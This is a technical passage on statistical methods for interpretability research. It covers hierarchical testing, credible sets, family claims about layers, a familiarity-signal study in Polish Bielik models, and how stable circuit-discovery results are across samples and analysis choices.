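Hierarchical testing begins with a large group and divides it as long as the data allow. *Hierarchical Testing in the High-Dimensional Setting with Correlated Variables* (Mandozzi and Bühlmann, 2013) builds on a procedure that Meinshausen proposed in 2008. The procedure uses a tree of nested groups and a valid p-value for each group. For a 32-layer network, the tree could start with all the layers and divide them successively into blocks of eight, blocks of four, pairs and single layers.

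The researcher tests the whole network first. If the result is significant, the researcher tests each block of eight, then tests the smaller blocks inside any significant one, and so on until nothing smaller is significant. The threshold shrinks with the size of the group:

threshold = 0.05 × (layers in the group / layers in the network)

That gives thresholds of 0.0125 for eight layers, 0.006 for four and 0.0016 for one. If layers 17 to 24 have a p-value of 0.004, layers 17 to 20 have 0.005, and no smaller group passes, the procedure reports layers 17 to 20. The chance of reporting any group with no real effect is at most 5%.

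*Group Inference in High Dimensions with Applications to Hierarchical Testing* (2019) points out that the researcher doesn't have to choose the width of the family in advance. The stronger the signal, the smaller the group. This is useful in genetics, where, according to *Hierarchical inference for genome-wide association studies* (2018), variables are often too highly correlated for a test to identify the effect of just one. The tree of groups must not depend on the outcome, and a tree based on layer order meets this requirement.

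The meaning of the result depends on how the p-value is defined. In Mandozzi and Bühlmann's version, a group is significant if it helps predict the outcome after accounting for every variable outside the group. Neighbouring layers share most of their information, so a block could carry a strong signal and still add nothing to the blocks around it. A team could instead run a search-aware null inside each block to test whether any of its layers carries a signal. But probes often succeed through most of a network, so nearly every block might pass. Neither test shows which block scores highest.

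Mandozzi and Bühlmann's guarantee also holds only if a preliminary step, which discards most variables, keeps all the relevant ones. They concede that this is hard to ensure when variables are highly correlated, although the method still worked well in their simulations.

### Credible sets

Geneticists often find that a stretch of DNA affects a trait but can't tell which variant in it is responsible, because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. Fine-mapping is the attempt to narrow down the candidates. *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) introduced SuSiE, a widely used fine-mapping method that models the trait as the sum of several effects, each from a single variant.

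For each effect, SuSiE calculates the probability that each variant is its source. As *Variant selection to maximize variance explained in cis-Mendelian randomization* describes, the researcher then adds variants to a set, from most to least probable, until their total probability passes 95%. Four layers with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.11 would form a 95% credible set, because they add up to 0.96 and the first three reach only 0.85. Researchers also require a minimum correlation between members, 0.5 in that study, so that a set can't combine unrelated variants.

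*Integration of Expression QTLs with fine mapping via SuSiE* formally defines a 95% credible set as a set of variables with at least a 95% probability of containing at least one that has a real effect. The aim is to report as many sets as the data support and keep each as small as possible. The probabilities are correct only if the statistical model and its starting assumptions are correct.

This approach would suit a search for one causal location, such as a single attention head that copies a name, if someone built a suitable model of patching effects. It suits probes less well because when eight layers all contain the same information, none of them is the one true source, so the probability that a given layer is the source has no clear meaning.

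### What makes a family claim testable

A family claim can be tested on new data only if the researcher fixes the rule that defines the family before seeing that data. "The middle third of the layers" qualifies, and so does "layers 16 to 22" if an earlier dataset suggested it. A rule such as "layers within 0.02 of the best" is less straightforward, because applying it to new data creates a new family. The researcher then has to state whether the prediction concerns the original layers or the overlap between the two families.

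The claim must also specify the complement, meaning the layers that the family should outscore. Neighbouring layers make a harder test than all the other layers, which include early layers that score badly for many properties. In the toy curve, layers 16 to 22 average 0.85 and the next seven layers average 0.78. The team could predict that, on new questions from the same source, the first average will be at least 0.03 higher than the second. Because the layers are fixed in advance, selection doesn't inflate either average.

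Gao and colleagues' study illustrates why researchers should state their prediction before testing it. After choosing layers 11 to 20, they compared the effect of swapping activations there with the effect at other layers. Swaps at layers 3 to 5 and 25 to 28 changed the output probabilities more, with average shifts of about 1.63 and 1.64 on their measure, compared with 1.49 for layers 11 to 20. A prediction that the chosen layers would have the largest effect would therefore have failed. They still preferred layers 11 to 20, reasonably, because swaps there distorted the outputs less overall and had fewer extreme effects, and they label the comparison as post hoc.

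Finally, the researcher has to report the family's width to answer the objection that a wide enough family always replicates. If there were no signal and every layer were equally likely to win, a new winner would fall inside a family of 11 out of 32 layers about 34% of the time, and inside a family of 29 about 91% of the time. Three new winners in a row would all fall inside the narrow family about 4% of the time and inside the wide one about 74% of the time. Replication is therefore good evidence for the narrow family but almost none for the wide one.

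That calculation is only a rough guide, since layers at the ends of a network or next to a gap in the search may win more often by chance. A team that already runs a search-aware null can get a better estimate by recording where the winner of each shuffled search falls. If 60% of the shuffled winners land in the family, it is unremarkable for the real winner to land there too.

The objection holds for a family that includes the whole network, which has no complement to compare it with and so can't fail a test. But much narrower families do fail. In the larger of *BLADE*'s two models, adjacent middle layers did slightly worse than random layers, and coarse claims about circuits have contradicted each other.

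### Known and invented names in four Polish models

Brzezinka's July 2026 study contains a well-tested claim about a signal and a much less tested claim about a family. Brzezinka tested whether a model's activations differ between names it knows and invented names before it writes any answer. The study used four Bielik models, a series built for Polish, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. The names covered 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones, plus equivalent lists of cities, writers and musicians. Each prompt asked who or what the name referred to, and Brzezinka read the activations at the prompt's last token.

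Two metrics measure how concentrated the activity in a layer's MLP is. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, its share of the total is:

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is Σ pᵢ², and the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. If one neuron has all the activity, the IPR is 1 and the entropy is 0. If n neurons share it equally, the IPR is 1/n and the entropy is log n.

IPR and entropy respond to different parts of the distribution. Suppose one neuron has half the activity and 100 others share the rest equally. Spreading the other half over 1,000 neurons instead barely changes the IPR, from 0.2525 to 0.2503, but raises the entropy from 3.0 to 4.1. A difference among many weakly active neurons would therefore show up mainly in the entropy.

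These are the results for famous against invented athletes, with layers numbered from 0. The held-out column comes from 200 random splits of the names, with the layer and metric chosen on one half and scored on the other. The last column is the level that only 5% of 10,000 shuffled searches exceeded.

| Model | Layers | Best entropy AUROC (layer) | Best IPR AUROC (layer) | Held-out AUROC | Null threshold |
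|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 32 | 0.946 (22) | 0.936 (22) | 0.928 | 0.701 |
| 4.5B | 60 | 0.984 (36) | 0.984 (50) | 0.968 | 0.713 |
| 7B | 40 | 0.957 (26) | 0.914 (17) | 0.940 | 0.705 |
| 11B | 50 | 0.896 (35) | 0.972 (35) | 0.970 | 0.709 |

No shuffled search matched the real result in any model. The held-out scores were 0.002 to 0.018 below the best scores, so choosing the layer and metric explains little of the result. The better metric also separated famous athletes from obscure real ones, with an AUROC between 0.971 and 1.000, so the signal doesn't depend on the invented names being odd strings of letters. The signal detects familiarity, but it did not reliably show whether the model's answers about famous athletes were correct.

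The exact settings were much less stable. Before calculating either metric, Brzezinka clipped each layer's activations at their 99th percentile. A check on the 1.5B model, using an earlier list with 41 names per group, tried other limits:

| Clipping limit | Best entropy AUROC | Best IPR AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 0.910 | 0.899 |
| 99th percentile | 0.944 | 0.933 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.890 | 0.836 |
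| No clipping | 0.905 | 0.889 |

The best layer changed with the clipping limit. At layer 22, entropy scored 0.946 in the main analysis, which clipped at the 99th percentile, but 0.509 at the 95th, 0.782 at the 99.9th and 0.731 without clipping. The signal survived at every limit, though a claim that layer 22 was best would not have. The 99th percentile was the most favourable of the four limits, and the null test didn't account for this advantage because it repeated the choice of layer and metric but not of limit. However, the advantage was only a few hundredths, too small to explain a score more than 0.2 above the threshold.

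The best metric also changed between models. Entropy did at least as well as the IPR in the three smaller models, but in the 11B model it scored 0.896 and the IPR scored 0.972. With held-out layer selection, entropy fell to 0.836 and the IPR stayed at 0.972. Brzezinka therefore claims only that at least one of the two metrics works very well in every model. The null test and the held-out scores both support this claim, because they allowed the search to choose between the same two metrics.

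### The shared band

Brzezinka also used the 90% rule to look for a range of relative depth that all four models share. The analysis covered entropy, the IPR, a linear probe and three other measures. Logit-lens entropy measures how uncertain the next-token prediction would be if the model stopped at a given layer. Attention entropy measures how widely attention spreads over the prompt, and effective rank measures how many dimensions the prompt's activations occupy.

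| Measure | Depth shared by all four models |
|---|---|
| Entropy of MLP activations | 0.48–0.77 |
| Linear probe | 0.34–1.00 |
| Logit-lens entropy | 0.58–0.68 |
| Attention entropy | 0.74 only |
| IPR | None |
| Effective rank | None |

The winning layers show the same contrast between the two main metrics. In order of model size, they were at depths of 0.71, 0.61, 0.67 and 0.71 for entropy, and 0.71, 0.85, 0.44 and 0.71 for the IPR. A claim that "concentration metrics peak in the middle-to-late layers" would therefore be wrong for the IPR.

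Brzezinka concludes that the band is a real feature of "entropy-flavored measures", but logit-lens entropy and attention entropy share no depth, because 0.74 is outside the range from 0.58 to 0.68. Effective rank is also calculated from an entropy but has no shared band. If the family had been defined in advance as "all entropy-based metrics", the claim would have failed.

The 90% rule also causes problems when a measure is weak. In the 1.5B model, logit-lens entropy reached only 0.722 at its best layer, so its band included layers scoring as low as 0.65. That is about the average winning score in shuffled searches with the two main metrics.

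Entropy and IPR scores also jumped up and down between neighbouring layers. A band that runs from the lowest qualifying layer to the highest can therefore include layers that fail the cutoff. Noise could then produce wide bands that overlap, so a shared band needs its own null test, in which the researcher shuffles the labels and recalculates the overlap. Brzezinka's null covers only the best score. But the IPR had no shared band, which suggests that overlap wasn't automatic.

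Comparing the four kinds of names within each model gives some support for the band. For the linear probe, the overlap between the bands, as a share of their combined range, rose from 0.74 in the smallest model to 0.91 in the largest. For entropy and the IPR, the common band was roughly 0.4 to 0.85. But in the 11B model the overlap was only 0.28, and the best depth varied by 0.45 across the kinds of names.

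The only choice the paper calls pre-registered was to make famous versus obscure real names the main comparison in a separate test on two of Google's Gemma 4 models. The reason was that some of the famous Poles might be unfamiliar to Gemma. Nothing in the paper indicates that Brzezinka planned the 90% rule or the grouping of entropy measures before seeing the scores. Brzezinka narrowed the claim from "entropy works" to "one of the two metrics works" after the 11B result. The band may still be right, but it is a hypothesis that the same data suggested.

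The Gemma models would have been a natural place to test the family. The familiarity signal appeared in both, with average AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.95 for famous against obscure real names, but Brzezinka reports no bands for either model. A proper test would fix the metric as entropy, the clipping limit as the 99th percentile and the family as depths 0.48 to 0.77. It would then compare the average AUROC inside that range with the average on either side, using a model that wasn't used to choose the range.

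## Circuit discovery, where coarse claims can fail too

A layer search picks one setting from a few dozen or a few hundred, while a circuit search picks a set of connections from thousands or tens of thousands. Repeated circuit searches can therefore differ in many more ways. Coarser claims about a circuit, such as whether it lies early or late in the network, can also fail.

### How a circuit search works

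Circuit discovery treats a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. Edges connect each node to the later nodes that read its output from the residual stream. Pythia-160m has 11,467 edges, and Pythia-410m has 80,581.

The search uses pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. For subject-verb agreement, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, give the example of "The book on the table" as the clean prompt and "The books on the table" as the corrupted one. Their output measure, M, is the probability of singular verbs minus the probability of plural verbs. A typical search has four steps:

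1. Run the model on the clean prompt, but replace the signal on one edge with the signal it carried on the corrupted prompt. The change in M is that edge's score.
2. Repeat this for every edge and every pair of prompts, and average each edge's scores over the pairs.
3. Keep the edges with the largest average scores, ignoring sign, up to a chosen number. These edges form the circuit.
4. Test the circuit by holding every other edge at its corrupted value and checking how much of the model's behaviour remains.

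The usual measure for the last step is faithfulness:

faithfulness = change in M with only the circuit active / change in M in the full model

If M rises from −0.4 on the corrupted prompt to 0.6 on the clean one in the full model, but only to 0.4 in the circuit, faithfulness is 0.8/1.0 = 0.8.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) estimate in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that exact scoring takes two runs of the model per edge and prompt, so scoring Pythia-410m on 1,000 prompts would take about 160 million runs. Most researchers therefore use an approximation called edge attribution patching (EAP). It multiplies the difference between an edge's clean and corrupted signals by the gradient of M, which measures how fast M changes as the signal changes. This scores every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over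 several points between the two prompts. An older method, ACDC, tests the edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the model's output.

Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed that patching experiments can give different results depending on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, credit Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) with warning that a circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how researchers switch off the rest of the network, and that a good average score can hide failures on individual prompts.

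### Why small changes in scores produce different circuits

Because of the cutoff in the third step, tiny changes in scores can produce a very different circuit. Suppose a search keeps 100 edges. Forty score far above the cutoff, and the other 60 come from a group of 200 with nearly equal scores. On new prompts, the search finds the same 40 edges, but its selection from the 200 is effectively random. Two random selections of 60 from 200 have 18 edges in common on average, so the two circuits share 58 of their 142 distinct edges, a Jaccard overlap of 0.41.

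The 200 edges are a plateau. If two circuits have the same number of edges and a Jaccard overlap of J, they share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their edges. An overlap of 0.41 means they share 58% of their edges, and an overlap of 0.8 means they share 89%.

Edge scores are noisy enough for this to matter. Méloux and colleagues calculated exact scores for GPT-2 small, a language model that many circuit studies use, and found that an edge's score typically varied between prompts by about half its average. With EAP, the variation was often larger than the average. If the variation equals the average, a mean over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 3% of its value, so an edge within a few percent of the cutoff could easily enter or leave the circuit when the prompts are resampled.

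### New samples and new wordings

Méloux and colleagues measured how much this noise changes the final circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They used three standard tasks, which were subject-verb agreement, indirect object identification and greater-than. In indirect object identification, the model completes a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom left the bar, Tom gave a coat to" with the name that appears only once. In the greater-than task, it completes "The siege lasted from 1741 to 17" with a later year.

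For their main test, they drew 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset and repeated the whole search on each resample. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets from the same broader source. Circuit error in this table is the fraction of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| What changed | Average Jaccard overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
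| Bootstrap resample of the same prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

They tentatively suggest reporting a circuit as stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. The observed 0.561 is well below that. Circuits in the two Llama models were less stable than those in GPT-2 small.

Rewording the prompts disturbs a circuit less than resampling them, which seems odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with the sample while the general mechanism is more robust. But they did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, so the last row covers fewer tasks than the first and the rows aren't directly comparable.

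They also kept the data fixed and compared seven combinations of scoring method, averaging rule and patching type on the greater-than task in the chat version of Llama. Six of the seven circuits had almost the same error, 0.19 or 0.20, but their overlap with the median circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1. Differences in circuit size explain some of this variation. The circuit with an overlap of 0.086 had 10 edges and the median circuit had 28, so their overlap could not have exceeded 10/28, or 0.36.

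The equivalent result for indirect object identification is harder to interpret. Overlap fell as low as 0.071, but the circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Since none of them reproduced the behaviour, their differences reveal little about how the model produces it.

Better scoring can remove some of the instability. Wu and colleagues point out that EAP-IG multiplies a signal's total change by an average gradient, even if most of the change happens where the gradient is small. Suppose a signal rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first half of the path between the two prompts, where the gradient is 1, and from 0.9 to 1 in the second half, where it is 3. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1 by the average gradient of 2, which gives 2. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each part of the change by its own gradient, which gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2,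 the signal's actual effect on the output. In their tests on four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits from separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful.

CEAP did not remove the effect of wording. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small, and the prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Noise alone would not sort circuits by template. Because people can express a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find one comprehensive circuit for it.

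This is hard to reconcile with the overlap of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, unless averaging explains that overlap. A search that averages over many templates can return much the same blend of mechanisms each time, even if the model never uses that blend on any single prompt. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) showed this blending by mixing two tasks that a model handles through different mechanisms. Standard methods returned one circuit that combined the two mechanisms. The paper proposes grouping prompts that the model processes similarly and finding a circuit for each group.

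### "Early" or "late"

A preregistered audit from August 2026 tested whether a much coarser description of a circuit would still hold when the method changed. It was motivated by the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach their decisions. Circuits are an obvious kind of evidence for this, so the audit checked whether two competent analysts with the same model and tool would file the same statement.

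The plan for a multiverse analysis of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small crossed seven kinds of analysis choice, using only options from published software, for a total of 15,840 specifications. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short standard statement based on features such as the circuit's size class and whether it lay early or late in the network. Only 7,561 specifications produced a statement.

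The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of specifications, and the most common statement accounted for 41.1% of the total. The median Jaccard overlap between circuits was 4%. The layer band was also unstable. It was "early" in 47.9% of cases and "late" in 43.6%, so two specifications picked at random would disagree about it about 57% of the time. Even a claim that dropped the exact edges and placed the circuit only in the early layers would have been wrong under most other specifications.

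Standardising the output metric, the most influential of the seven planned choices, lowered the disagreement only from 73% to 59%. Circuit size mattered more, although it was not a planned choice. Each specification's threshold rule determined the size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Comparing only circuits of the same size reduced the disagreement to 27%.

That 27% combines very different results. This table gives the share of same-size pairs with different statements, for the discovered circuits and for random ones:

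| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Up to 200 edges, the discovered circuits gave more consistent statements than random ones, so the searches were detecting something real about the model. With 5,000 edges or more, every discovered circuit of a given size produced the same statement, but so did every random circuit, so those statements are no evidence of where the mechanism is. Leaving out these large circuits raises the disagreement between circuits of the same size from 27% to about 45%. Size therefore explains much of the 73%, but not why circuits of equal size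 differ.

The headline figure also depends on which specifications remained after the audit discarded 52.3% of them. The losses were uneven, so some output metrics have more weight than others in the remaining pool. One of the seven discovery objectives in the software did not run on this task. The audit set its discard rule in advance and repaired no discarded specifications, which prevents selective repair but leaves the weighting uneven.

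The results cover one model and one task. The audit also preregistered a smaller replication on Pythia-160m, with success criteria and 924 combinations of choices, but the replication had not been run when these findings were reported.

### Different edges, same computation

Low overlap would matter less if the different circuits did the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model has to predict the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands in the training data, from rare to very common, plus a control mixture. The same rule solves the task in every band.

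They used ACDC to find circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and each of the five conditions, they ran the search on three independently drawn sets of prompts, which gave 75 circuits.

Circuits differed within bands as well as between them. In the largest model, the average Jaccard overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band. Yet a circuit found on one set of prompts worked about as well on another set from the same band, averaging 99% to 102% of its original accuracy.

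They then took the edges that appeared in only one band's circuit and added them to a shared core. The benefit on the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as on that band's own prompts. If the edges performed a computation specific to that band, they should have helped mainly on its prompts. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

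The edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest, so requiring an edge to appear in all five was too strict. Vote-splitting may explain this. If a model has several interchangeable routes and each search keeps a different one, the intersection contains none of them.

The band-specific edges also looked like members of a plateau. Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked all the edges again with EAP-IG and checked where ACDC's choices ranked. Edges common to all five conditions mostly ranked well inside a cutoff for a circuit of the same size, while the typical band-specific edge ranked outside it, at 1.1 to 3.3 times the cutoff rank.

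A circuit's apparent quality also depends on which edges the test keeps. Many studies use a loose test that keeps every outgoing edge from any component with at least one edge in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the edges that the search had selected. For the five-condition core, accuracy was 0.22 to 0.85 higher under the looser test because the model could use edges outside the circuit. A study that used only the looser test could miss how incomplete its circuit was.

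To check that the test could detect different mechanisms, they also built a task with two. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. Switching off attention heads or MLPs confirmed that six of the models used separate components for the two rules. In those models, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule.

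The main result has limits. Circuits did slightly better on their own band, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. This advantage vanished when the researchers set switched-off edges to zero instead of using corrupted values, but zeroing also left the three largest models nearly useless, so there was little room for a difference to show. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement found equally broad transfer, though one of the five models had a small but significant advantage on its own band. The researchers recorded which edges a circuit used but not at which token positions, so they could have missed specialisation by position.

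These findings make it risky to infer different mechanisms from different edges, including those in the separate groups of circuits that Wu and colleagues found for different templates. They also suggest that coarse claims should describe what a circuit's parts do, as in "the model copies with previous-token and induction heads", rather than where they are, as in "the circuit is early". In the copying task, the heads that attend to the previous token and the induction heads were concentrated in the core that the circuits shared. Similarly, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) had already reported that the attention heads in a circuit changed as Pythia models trained, while the overall algorithm stayed the same.

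### How to measure whether two circuits agree

The audit also measured what its circuits did, using the same measures as Bayat Makou and colleagues, and came to the opposite conclusion. It found that pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on an average of 60.3% of prompts. It then calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

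Suppose two circuits are each right on 90% of prompts. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Observed agreement of 82% gives a kappa of 0, and 91% gives 0.5. In the audit, kappa was only 0.015. According to the audit, interchangeable circuits should get the same prompts right, so these circuits could not be interchangeable.

However, many of the circuits barely performed the task. A third of them had only ten edges, and accuracy at the low end was 0.51, about chance for a choice between two names. Two circuits performing at chance will have a kappa near 0 whatever mechanism the full model uses. But weak circuits can't fully explain the low kappa, because it stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where accuracy reached 0.95.

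The circuits in the copying task had low kappas too. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts, but kappa was near 0 for pairs from the same band and between 0.15 and 0.27 for pairs from different bands. The two studies obtained similar values but interpreted them differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that errors vary from one search to the next, with no pattern by band.

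When two circuits are accurate, kappa depends mostly on whether their few errors fall on the same prompts. A kappa near 0 could mean that the circuits are separate mechanisms or that they are incomplete copies of one mechanism, each missing different edges, since either pair could fail on different prompts.

Experiments that intervene on the model are more informative. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the residual-stream vector at the last position of a prompt from one frequency band and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted vector's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This test uses the full model, so it doesn't depend on which edges a search selected.

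The copying experiment kept the search method fixed and changed the prompts, while the audit kept the task fixed and changed the method. ACDC may therefore find interchangeable circuits for copying even if the audit's seven sets of analysis choices produce circuits for indirect object identification that aren't interchangeable. Settling the question would take transfer tests on the audit's more accurate circuits.

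### More than one correct circuit

More data and better scoring reduce instability only if there is one correct circuit to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), an earlier paper from Méloux and colleagues' group, used the statistical idea of identifiability to examine whether the field's criteria guarantee a single correct circuit. A quantity is identifiable if perfect knowledge of the data would leave only one possible value for it.

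The paper used networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The search found 85 circuits that reproduced this network's behaviour perfectly. Low circuit error was therefore not enough to identify one of them as *the* circuit.

A single circuit could also have several valid interpretations that assigned different logical roles to its parts. When the researchers instead started with a candidate algorithm and looked for a matching part of the network, more than one algorithm passed the usual causal tests, and one algorithm could match several parts of the network. The problem persisted in larger networks and with different training.

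Méloux and colleagues distinguish non-identifiability from the instability they measured in language models. Non-identifiability would persist with unlimited data, whereas some of the variation between their circuits could come from small samples or crude approximations. High instability is therefore consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it.

Stability doesn't prove uniqueness either. A program that always listed the 85 XOR circuits in the same order and returned the first would have a Jaccard overlap of 1 between runs, even though the other 84 circuits would explain the network equally well. Requiring an overlap of at least 0.8 therefore tests only whether a search is repeatable.

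### What a stability guarantee covers

Researchers can also build stability into the search. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) wraps any discovery method in a procedure that resembles stability selection. The procedure deletes each example from the dataset with probability p, runs the search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes an edge in the circuit if the edge appears in more than a fraction τ of the runs, and excludes it if it is absent from more than τ. It abstains on the remaining edges and leaves them out of the circuit too.

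The guarantee covers edits to the dataset, meaning added, removed or replaced examples. Suppose someone makes r edits. In a fraction p^r of the runs, the random deletions happen to remove every edited example, and the edits make no difference. The edits can therefore lower an edge's frequency by at most 1 − p^r. An edge that started above τ will stay above one half as long as p^r is at least 1.5 − τ, which gives the largest permitted number of edits:

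r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Anani and colleagues use τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6 for image models, which gives r = 1. They report guarantees for up to 59 edits, but with the same τ that requires p = 0.99, so each run would keep only about 1% of the examples. The base method has to work on samples that small, which is practical only with a large dataset.

Anani and colleagues' theorem says that the decision about a certified edge stays the same after any permitted edit, but their formula ensures only that the edge still appears in most runs. For example, a search might always select a certain edge unless one unusual prompt is present. Adding that prompt is a single edit. The edge then appears only when the prompt is deleted, so with p = 0.6 its frequency falls from 1 to 0.6. That is still a majority of runs, but it is below τ, so the procedure would abstain if applied again.

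The guarantee also applies to only one discovery method with fixed options. It doesn't cover changes to the output metric, patching type or circuit size, which are the sort of choices that altered the audit's statements. It usually doesn't cover a new template either, because that means replacing every prompt, which is far more than r edits. It also doesn't address non-identifiability, since a search can choose the same one of 85 equally good circuits on every subsample.

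Within those limits, certified circuits on GPT-2 small matched the perfect accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits on three tasks with 58%, 38% and 75% fewer edges. Anani and colleagues chose p and τ separately for each task and reported the best combination, so these reductions are probably somewhat inflated. When they repeated the search on a different kind of data, certified circuits generally overlapped more across searches than ordinary ones did, but the main comparison used image models.

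*CIRCUS* (2026) applies the same kind of counting to the analyst's choices. It runs circuit discovery under many configurations, records how often each edge appears, and sorts the edges into a stable core, configuration-dependent edges, and noise. This covers variation that dataset edits leave out, but the frequencies describe only the configurations included. An edge could move from the core to the configuration-dependent group if another analyst added a different pruning rule. The experiments used models with one to two billion parameters and short factual prompts.

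## Which claims to state about a family and which about a single setting

Two circuits can perform the same computation while sharing few edges, so a claim about the computation can hold even if a claim about the edges fails. Broad claims about layers and metrics can likewise hold when more specific ones fail. The same search may suggest both that wrong answers can be detected from the activations and that layer 18 is the best layer for detecting them, but the second claim needs far more evidence.

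### Six kinds of claim

The model sentences below are invented, and most of them use the toy team's search.

| Claim | What it should describe | Evidence it needs | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information is present | The whole search grid | A search-aware null, plus untrained copies if the claim is about learning | "At least one of our 640 settings separates right answers from wrong ones." |
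| It is concentrated in a region | A family | A range fixed in advance that beats its neighbours on new data | "On new questions, layers 16 to 22 averaged 0.05 more than the next seven layers." |
| One model has more of it | The search procedure | The same search inside each model's training data, then a comparison on held-out data | "Under the same search, model A's held-out AUROC was 0.04 higher than model B's." |
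| One metric is best | A metric averaged over a family of layers | Paired comparisons on several new datasets | "Across layers 16 to 22, cosine distance beat Manhattan distance on all four question sets." |
| One component does the computation | A single setting | A clear lead on fresh data, and interventions that work there but fail on its rivals | "Removing head 5 in layer 9 stopped the copying, and removing any other head did not." |
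| A detector works | One frozen detector | Its score on new data from the conditions of use | "The layer-18 detector scored 0.85 on 1,000 new answers." |

A claim that information is present needs only one setting to work, so it can remain true under almost any change of winner, but it is also the least informative kind of claim. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe was 100% accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images. This is strong evidence that the information is present, but it gives no reason to prefer one region over another.

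A comparison between models shouldn't rest on one layer number. Each model should also have the same number of candidate settings, so that none gets the advantage the deep speech models had in the vowel study.

Claims about the best metric often rest on one layer of one model, but in Brzezinka's study the best metric changed between models. Averaging over a family of layers keeps the result from depending on one layer that scored well by chance, but only tests on more datasets and models can show whether the ranking holds generally.

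### A detector needs one layer

A detector's user has to pick a layer, but it doesn't have to be the best one. The claim is about the frozen detector, including its token position, metric, clipping limit and threshold. The claim about the layer-18 detector is still true even if layer 19 would have done slightly better.

The new data should resemble the conditions of use, including how common wrong answers are. With typical bell-shaped scores, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 has a threshold at which it flags about 73% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Half the toy team's answers are wrong, so most flags at that threshold would be correct. If only 10% were wrong, 1,000 answers would produce about 73 correct flags and 180 false ones. A claim that the detector works should therefore give its error rates at the chosen threshold as well as its AUROC.

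The right number of layers also depends on the use. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects a single layer for detecting a behaviour. For steering (adding a vector to the activations to change what the model does), it selects a block of five adjacent layers, because the causal effect is spread across neighbouring layers. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that the effect of steering one layer disappeared a few layers later, whereas steering a range of layers changed the output.

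### Components that recur exactly

A scientific claim about one component has to meet two conditions. The component must beat the runner-up on fresh data, because a search returns a top scorer even when several components perform about equally well. Interventions on the other candidates must also fail to produce the effect, because an effect at one location doesn't rule out the same effect at another.

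Some components nearly meet both. Massive activations are a few numbers in a token's vector, usually the first token's, that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced them in Qwen3-4B to layer 7. The layer was the same for mathematics, logic, common-sense questions and open-ended text, and for inputs from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000.

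The intervention results were less clear-cut. When Shi and colleagues removed the MLP from layer 7, large activations still appeared in the middle of the network but then faded. The intact model produces massive activations again in its last two layers. Layer 7 is where they normally first arise, but other layers can produce them too.

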